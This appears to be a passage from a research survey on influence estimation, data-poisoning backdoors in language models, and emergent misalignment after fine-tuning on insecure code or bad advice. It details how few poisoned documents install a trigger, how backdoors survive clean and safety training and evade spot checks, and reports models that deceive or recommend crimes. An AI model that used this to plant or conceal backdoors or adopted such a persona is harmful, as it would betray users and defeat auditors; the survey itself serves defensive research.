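*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) proposes one remedy, which is to rescale every gradient to length 1 before comparing them. *Under the Influence* does the same, but to stop a few very large gradients from dominating the scores. Rescaling can't recover a direction from a gradient that is exactly zero. It also discards information about the size of the effect, so it is better for ranking examples than for predicting what removing one would do.

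### What the formula measures in a neural network

Large neural networks rarely meet the formula's assumption of a bowl-shaped loss at its minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well, so there may be no single minimum for the formula to track. They add that the loss can curve downward in some directions, which would make dividing by the curvature meaningless.

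Grosse and colleagues therefore use a version of the curvature that is never negative, and add damping to keep the division stable. Following earlier work, they also reinterpret the formula as estimating the effect of a local adjustment to the finished model. The adjustment makes the model fit one example slightly better or worse, with penalties for changing its other outputs or moving far from its current parameters. The definition of influence instead compares two complete training runs, so they expect the formula to miss cases in which training would have reorganized the model's internal workings.

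### Flat directions in real networks

Even if the formula is only approximate for a neural network, the link it relies on between rarity and low curvature may still hold. In the regression, the loss on a single rare example curves as sharply along the rare weight as the loss on a common example does along the common weight. But only 10 of the 100,000 examples have the rare feature, and the loss on the rest doesn't change with the rare weight, so the average curvature along that weight is only 10/100,000, or 0.0001.

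Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in an image classifier and in the open 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo 2. Earlier studies showed that the loss on an individual memorized example is sharply curved, so a small change to the parameters can disrupt the model's memory of it. Merullo and colleagues argue that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply in its own direction, and that these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over many examples. Abilities used on many inputs depend on directions in which the loss is moderately curved for all of them.

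They tested this by deleting the flatter directions from some of the weights in three of the language model's layers. The procedure did not use a list of memorized passages, except to choose which layers to edit. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages from its training data word for word. Afterward it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

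| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on the least common kinds of factual question, such as naming a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on common kinds, such as naming a country's largest city, hardly changed. The regression would predict this, although the ranking by frequency was rough and came from an older model trained on different data. The arithmetic result complicates the explanation because sums are presumably common in the training data, so flat directions must hold more than traces of rare examples. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorizes arithmetic problems or calculates using parameters that few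 other tasks use.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) planted a rare feature by adding a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 to 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a strong pattern of random pixels, one to three altered training images were enough to raise this count significantly in all three datasets. Smaller patterns generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, as the regression would suggest for queries without the rare feature.

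Yang and colleagues could weaken the effect by penalizing large weights or adding random noise to the training images, but not by clipping large gradients. In the regression, a penalty on large weights adds the same stiffness in every direction, which matters most where the data provide almost none. Noise in the inputs has a similar effect because it gives every feature some variation. Like a cap on memorization, both remedies would presumably also weaken the influence of rare examples that the model should learn from.

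A planted feature's effect also depends on its direction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves for a class of linear models that a backdoor takes hold most strongly along the direction in which the clean data vary least. Experiments with a deeper image classifier showed the same tendency. Clean data that hardly vary in a direction do little to counteract a change to the model in that direction.

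### Counting exposures during training

The influence function starts from a finished model, but the effect of rarity can also be followed step by step during training. Suppose that each time the model trains on an example with the rare feature, the gap between that feature's weight and its target shrinks by 2%. After t such exposures, 0.98ᵗ of the gap is left, which is 82% after 10 exposures, 36% after 50 and 0.6% after 250. Ten examples provide 50 exposures over five passes through the data.

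Unrelated examples don't change the rare weight, however many there are, because their gradient with respect to it is zero. After 250 consistent exposures, adding or removing one makes little difference, as with the redundant copies of the beekeeper's conversation earlier.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, analyze a similar toy problem in which every class of example has its own weight. After t steps of gradient descent, the share of the gap that remains is

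(1 − step size × frequency of the class)ᵗ

A feature's frequency is also the curvature in the direction of its weight, so a rare feature's weight is slow to learn as well as easy to move. If a feature appears in 10 of 100,000 examples and the model trains on one example at a time with a step size of 0.02, 37% of the gap remains after five passes through the data, or 500,000 steps. Counting exposures gives nearly the same result, 36%.

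Under the formula, the amount of unrelated data does matter if training doesn't go through all of it. If unrelated examples make the dataset ten times larger but the number of steps stays the same, the rare class's frequency and expected number of exposures both fall to a tenth. Each exposure also closes less of the gap in a larger batch, because the rare example's gradient is averaged with those of more unrelated examples.

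Language models learn rare things faster than this formula implies, because developers usually train them with an optimizer called Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter that normally receives tiny gradients can move about as far as any other. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small language model with both methods, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. They found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits after adding about 10,000 new classes with five examples each.

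Even with enough training steps, the rare feature needs to have little overlap with common data. If a model represents an odd phrase with the same parameters it uses for ordinary words, training on ordinary text will keep changing those parameters. Kunstner and colleagues note that when examples have almost no overlap, gradient descent learns each one independently and class imbalance stops mattering.

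The examples with the feature also need consistent targets. Suppose the ten rare examples have a target of 1, and the developer adds 90 examples with the same feature and a target of 0. The weight will settle at 0.1, whereas adding ten million examples without the feature would have left it at 1. Additional data therefore dilutes a poisoned example only if it shares the example's feature and has a different target.

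This is a toy model. A real network has no separate weight for each feature, and the way it represents features changes as it learns. The figures of 10,000 times the influence and 250 exposures illustrate the mechanism, but they do not predict how many examples would change a particular language model.

### Outliers with opposing signals

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) gives earlier evidence that a few unusual examples can have a large effect on real networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, and at various steps picked out the training images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. Many of these formed pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but required opposite responses to it. In one pair, one group showed planes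 and the other showed other things, all against a bright blue sky. Another pair was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. An example in text is the colon, which is followed by the word "the" in some passages and by a line break in others.

Rosenfeld and Risteski explain the effect using images that contain sky. Early in training, the network learns to associate sky with planes because this quickly reduces the loss. Soon, plane images push the network toward predicting "plane" as strongly as other images with sky push it away. As training continues, the network amplifies its internal features, and its output becomes more sensitive to small changes in how it uses the sky. Training steps then begin to overshoot, with one making "plane" more likely for every image with sky and the next making it less likely. The losses on plane images and other sky images swing in opposite directions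 by growing amounts until the overall loss spikes, after which the network may rely less on the sky. When the researchers gave the network a plain sky-colored image during training, its predictions swung back and forth in this way.

They saw similar behavior in other image classifiers and in a small language model. But they grouped the images by eye and did not try to define an outlier formally. They also left open whether reducing the influence of these groups improves training or merely accompanies the improvement.

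Unlike the ten rare examples in the regression, these outliers lie in directions of high curvature. An example's contribution to curvature grows with the square of the feature's size. If the rare feature had a value of 100 instead of 1, the average curvature along its weight would be 10 × 100²/100,000, or 1, about the same as for the common feature. A small group of examples with a large feature can therefore create high curvature in the loss for the whole dataset. When those examples have opposing gradients, they can disrupt training without any one of them having much influence on the final model.

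Researchers have since found opposed gradients on a larger scale in language models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes a slowdown during training to "zero-sum learning", in which the model can no longer improve on some examples without getting worse on others. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that Adam works well because it takes smaller steps in the steep directions where outliers conflict, while Kunstner and colleagues emphasize its faster progress on rare classes. These explanations are compatible, and Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that class imbalance is the only reason Adam works well.

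Conflicting outliers are easy for an auditor to notice because they have large gradients and losses that swing during training. An auditor who relies on these signs would probably miss a rare example that nothing contradicts, because once the model has fitted it, its loss stays low and its gradient stays small.

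## Backdoors from a fixed number of examples

The exposure calculation in the previous section implies that a model should learn a backdoor after a certain number of poisoned examples, however much unrelated data surrounds them. Researchers studying attacks on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be implausibly many documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested what happens when the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while models and datasets grow.

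### 250 documents at every size

The team trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models had proportionally more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The team trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

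Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviors appear only after fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of each model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

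With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. Anthropic published charts of the results, and the last two columns of this table are approximate readings from them:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents seen before the backdoor appeared | Final rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
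|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest to learn the backdoor, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models whose training data included only 100 poisoned documents may have had slightly too few to learn it.

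Because model size and clean data grew together, more clean data might have diluted the poison while larger models needed fewer examples to learn it, and the two effects could have canceled out. The extra runs help separate them. For the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. That is only a fourfold range, so it doesn't rule out a small diluting effect.

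### Share, density and later clean training

To save compute, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint about halfway through. The backdoor in these tests made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

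In another test, the researchers took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches, so up to four times as much earlier clean training made little difference. But four batches contain about 4,000 examples, which is probably more than the attack required. In other runs, putting more poisoned examples in each batch made each one less effective.

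Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The Adam optimizer may contribute because it rescales its steps, so ten poisoned examples in one batch won't necessarily move the parameters ten times as far as one. The effect appeared only at high densities, which the researchers don't expect in realistic attacks.

They also continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps after the backdoor's success rate had reached nearly 100%. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures last longest. In a separate run near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of clean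 training lowered the success rate by about the same amount.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but this became rare as training continued. A backdoor can therefore become harder to discover by accident while it is still fairly effective.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about ten harmful examples weakened its refusals. Those examples made up the whole dataset, so the result didn't show how much clean data would dilute their effect. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues found evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues then varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately.

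They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the success rate. They fitted a formula to the results: the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset of 100,000 requires only about three more than a dataset of 1,000. They caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

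One of these models was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but they couldn't determine why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

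Spot checks are a weak defense against so few poisoned examples. If 50 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads a random 1,000 has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance requires reading about 5,800 examples, or about 58,000 in a dataset of a million with the same 50. The reviewer also has to recognize a poisoned example when they see it.

The order of the examples mattered more than their share. When all the poisoned examples came first, 20 were enough to create the backdoor, but its success rate fell almost to zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples. When they came last, 20 were too few but 100 were enough, and more clean fine-tuning beforehand raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples roughly evenly, and the attack worked best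 when they were spread evenly.

### What the exposure calculation leaves out

The exposure calculation predicts the main result but is less accurate about how the effect grows with each exposure. If each exposure closed a fixed percentage of the remaining gap, the first exposures would have the largest effect. But in the pretraining runs, the trigger did almost nothing until the model had seen 100 or more poisoned documents, and then its effect rose steeply. The parameters may have been moving steadily toward a point where the output changed suddenly, but a calculation with one weight and one target can't show where that point is.

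The calculation also implies that a learning rate 16 times as high should cut the number of exposures needed to about a sixteenth. For GPT-3.5 with 1,000 training examples, it cut the number only from 90 to 20. The backdoor also fades under clean training, and earlier clean training makes it harder to install. Neither would happen if unrelated data had no effect on the rare weight, so both results suggest that the trigger shares at least some parameters with ordinary text.

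How much backdoors have in common with other rare text probably depends on the trigger. Attackers choose triggers unlike other data, and most rare text is less distinctive. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. They compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. At the same number of repeats, the model trained on more data memorized almost every kind of inserted text less well. In a smaller model, text inserted only during the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end.

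The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the near-constant number. A biography consists of ordinary words and many specific details, so later text keeps changing the parameters that store it. The gibberish backdoor is a single rule attached to a phrase found nowhere else. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, the near-constant number applies to distinctive triggers and not to rare examples in general.

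*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers some theoretical support by analyzing a toy classifier. In this model, the trigger shifts an input in a direction in which clean inputs also vary, and a stronger trigger shifts it further. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original value requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The share still matters in this model, but less for networks that learn their own features, as language models do.

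The calculation also treats all poisoned examples as interchangeable, but Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show in *Pick Your Poison* that the choice of examples matters. In three experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they kept the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. So even if a given number of randomly chosen examples fails to create a backdoor, that number is not a safe limit. Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

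General damage to a model follows a different pattern. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the pretraining data and found that the models' predictions of clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

### More complex behaviors and later training

Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviors, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more examples. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they do. Both tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands.

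In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model add a harmful action to its normal work as an agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was much higher. The model never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

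The trigger may be part of the reason. It was a particular year in the system date, and the clean examples also contained dates, so they had more in common with the trigger than they would have had with an odd phrase. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer watching the loss would have had no warning, and an auditor who retrained the model once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the data.

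In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further with clean demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a file path as the trigger, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of data, so this is more direct evidence that larger models are easier to poison.

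The number of documents was also far larger than 250, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, with a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full 0.1%. The 1.4% comes from a single run, but it suggests that ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack required barely installed this behavior. Neither this study nor *SilentCall* tested a model larger than the 13-billion-parameter one that Souly and colleagues trained, so applying the near-constant number of documents to the largest commercial models remains an extrapolation.

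Souly and colleagues also took most of their measurements before any safety training. In a small test of what such training might do, they taught backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 training examples reduced the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This training directly opposed the backdoor's behavior. Ordinary safety training similarly opposes backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, but not necessarily other backdoors.

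Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning while backdoors against refusals mostly did not, and Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor's success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its tasks. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after training on clean demonstrations and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed most of the backdoor's effect.

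## Which examples cause broad misalignment after fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning data affects a model's behavior in almost every kind of conversation, whereas a backdoor changes it only when a trigger appears. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. When they reworded the requests to ask for insecure code for a security course and kept nearly the same answers, most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on what the exchange implied about the answerer's intentions, as well as on the flawed code.

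Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another model grade the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of answers graded below some cutoff. This rate depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are only roughly comparable. Betley and colleagues measured 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rate also changes with the grader and the cutoff, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

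### A persona the model already has

The leading explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This "toxic persona" feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the answers harmful, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less harmful.

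During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice favors any change to the parameters that makes bad advice more probable. One such change is strengthening a harmful persona, which also affects answers on other subjects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar persona features in four open models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

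Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. He had an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same responses twice, with instructions describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing those differences throughout a later fine-tuning run cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But he tested only one model, and the procedure also stopped it from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked learning from the data in general.

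In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false but harmless mathematical answers. As the answers became more wrong, the misalignment rate rose from 4% to over 60%. The paper suggests that the cause is an inconsistency between the answers a model gives after training and the ones to which it still assigns a higher probability. If so, a search for harmful content would miss the responsible examples.

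### How this differs from a backdoor

A backdoor resembles the rare weight in the earlier regression, which only ten examples could change. Emergent misalignment is different if the persona explanation is right, because bad advice on subjects as unrelated as brakes and job interviews then strengthens the same persona. Harmful examples may be few compared with everything the model has learned from, but their content is not rare, because each shares its most important feature with the others.

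Good examples can also weaken the persona. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. By contrast, the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments faded only slowly with further training on clean data.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful responses for one combination of subject and task, such as financial tutoring, and tested them on other combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in a different subject than to a different task in the same subject. Training on good responses from almost any combination reversed the misalignment.

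### Ranking 5,900 pieces of bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all harmful examples matter equally, as they might if each one strengthens the same persona. The experiments fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on datasets of bad advice from Wang and colleagues. Each run used 5,900 examples about careers, education or car maintenance. Before this training, the model gave acceptable answers to more than 95% of the test questions. After training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

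They built the query from the fine-tuned model's own answers to 44 questions, ten per question. They weighted each answer by how far a judge model's score for it was above or below the average for that question. This made the query measure what separates harmful answers from harmless ones rather than what all the answers share, such as being in English.

The training examples were scored in two ways. The first was an influence function with EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the loss curvature practical to compute. The second was gradient similarity, which measures how closely an example's gradient aligns with the query's and ignores curvature. The two methods gave similar results, with EK-FAC performing slightly better.

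To check the scores, Paulo and colleagues removed groups of examples and retrained the model 12 times for each group, combining four random initializations with three orderings of the data. They made the same comparison using WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses:

| Career-advice examples removed before retraining | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
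| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The examples clearly differ in influence. Building the query from only 22 of the 44 questions gave nearly the same results, which suggests that they don't depend on using the same questions for scoring and testing. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the data, the rate generally fell with the tenth's influence. It was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential.

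Removing bad advice can make a model worse. In the regression, a weight settles at the average of its targets, so removing the examples with the lowest targets raises the weight, even if every target is above zero. Mildly bad advice may similarly keep the persona weaker than the worst advice alone would make it. This would explain why models trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned, but less severely. The misalignment was less severe partly because these examples also taught the narrow behavior less well. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice within the training subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full set.

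### Few examples are needed, and most are replaceable

Fine-tuning on 5% of the career advice, or 295 examples, was enough to misalign the model. A random selection of that size produced a slightly higher rate of misalignment than the full 5,900 examples. The rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues selected.

A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. But this run may have been too short to teach the model much, because 59 examples fill fewer than four batches of 16 and the learning rate normally took ten steps to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the examples about 100 times to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full set's misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

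This redundancy limits what an auditor can achieve by deleting the most influential examples. Deleting the top fifth leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times the 295 needed to misalign the model when examples are chosen at random. Leaving fewer than 295 would mean deleting over 95% of the dataset. Unlike the ten copies of the beekeeper's conversation, these examples share little text, since one advises a paralegal and another a landscaper.

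The figure of 295 applies to this model and this kind of advice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples of insecure code, although it had learned more than 90% of the coding task.

### Harmful examples are not always influential

WildGuard labeled all the bad advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by how strongly it favored that label. The table shows that this ranking predicted the effect of removing examples less well than influence did. They then made a dataset of half good and half bad advice, which WildGuard told apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. EK-FAC scored 0.917, yet removing the top 20% of its ranking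 lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the top 20% of WildGuard's. Some of the bad advice that WildGuard caught presumably had little effect on the model.

For the mixed dataset, keeping only the lowest-ranked examples worked much better than deleting the highest-ranked ones. Models trained only on the 20% with the lowest influence scores, or the 20% that WildGuard rated safest, showed no misalignment, while a random 20% still produced a misaligned model. This method requires the dataset to contain enough good examples, and it discards most of the data.

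The most influential career advice was often absurd. One answer told an aspiring digital marketer to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. A typical low-influence answer recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence was moderately correlated with how wrong and how overconfident an answer was. However, selecting examples by a language model's ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

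Datasets with more obviously harmful advice don't always cause more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, partly because their grading excluded absurd answers. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of 21.7%, while more explicitly harmful advice about extreme sports produced only 6.4%. An auditor who looks for the most shocking examples could therefore concentrate on the wrong ones.

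### Models disagree about which examples matter

Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. All became misaligned, and for each one, removing the most influential 20% of examples led to a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential 20%. But the rankings of examples differed between models. On the car-maintenance advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement between models.

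When the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, the gap in results between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more closely than models from different families. An auditor who scores the data with a smaller or more convenient model may therefore get a ranking that is only partly right for the model being audited.

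Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a more extreme mismatch. They tested whether the gradients of a model's harmful answers were more similar to those of insecure-code examples than to those of matched secure code. In two already misaligned models, the AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. When they used the other model's harmful answers as the query, the AUC fell only to 0.832 for Mistral, but for Qwen it fell to 0.247, meaning that secure code usually ranked above insecure code.

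The ranking also depends on when an auditor computes it. Rankings computed with the same models before fine-tuning on insecure code had AUCs of 0.431 and 0.552, close to guessing, so screening a dataset for this effect with an unmodified model would have failed. Reddy and colleagues had more success with a general loss of safety. They used gradients from an unmodified Qwen model to identify examples whose removal made Qwen, Llama and Olmo models harder to attack. They suggest that the connection between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct, and so more specific to each model.

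### How small a harmful share is enough

Most examples in a fine-tuning set are normally good. Published estimates of the share of harmful examples that causes broad misalignment range from 1% to more than 75%, partly because researchers test for different things.

The highest estimates of how much bad data it takes come from tests for openly malicious or immoral answers. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and found misalignment once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when insecure code made up 75% of the examples. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Their charts show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers about finance, health or law were wrong, and none from wrong code at any share. But they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%,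 which is hard to reconcile with the charts.

Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment when 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were harmful, although the toxic persona feature had already become more active. Paulo and colleagues' model became misaligned after training on only 295 harmful examples and nothing else. The two studies used different models and data, but good answers to similar questions probably dilute the harmful ones, as examples with opposing targets do in the regression. The harmful share should therefore matter more for emergent misalignment than for a backdoor, whose trigger is absent from the clean data.

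Tests of dishonesty give much lower thresholds. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own stated knowledge under pressure. A 1% share of harmful answers lowered the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25% and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 8%. On a separate deception test, they put the thresholds at 2% for Qwen and 30% for Llama.

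The deception thresholds are weak evidence. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% harmful data, a difference of about seven answers on a test of roughly 180 questions. Llama's rate was lower with 5% harmful data than with none, and lower with 50% than with 30%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1 to 5% of the data is harmful, and only marginal improvement when larger shares are reduced.

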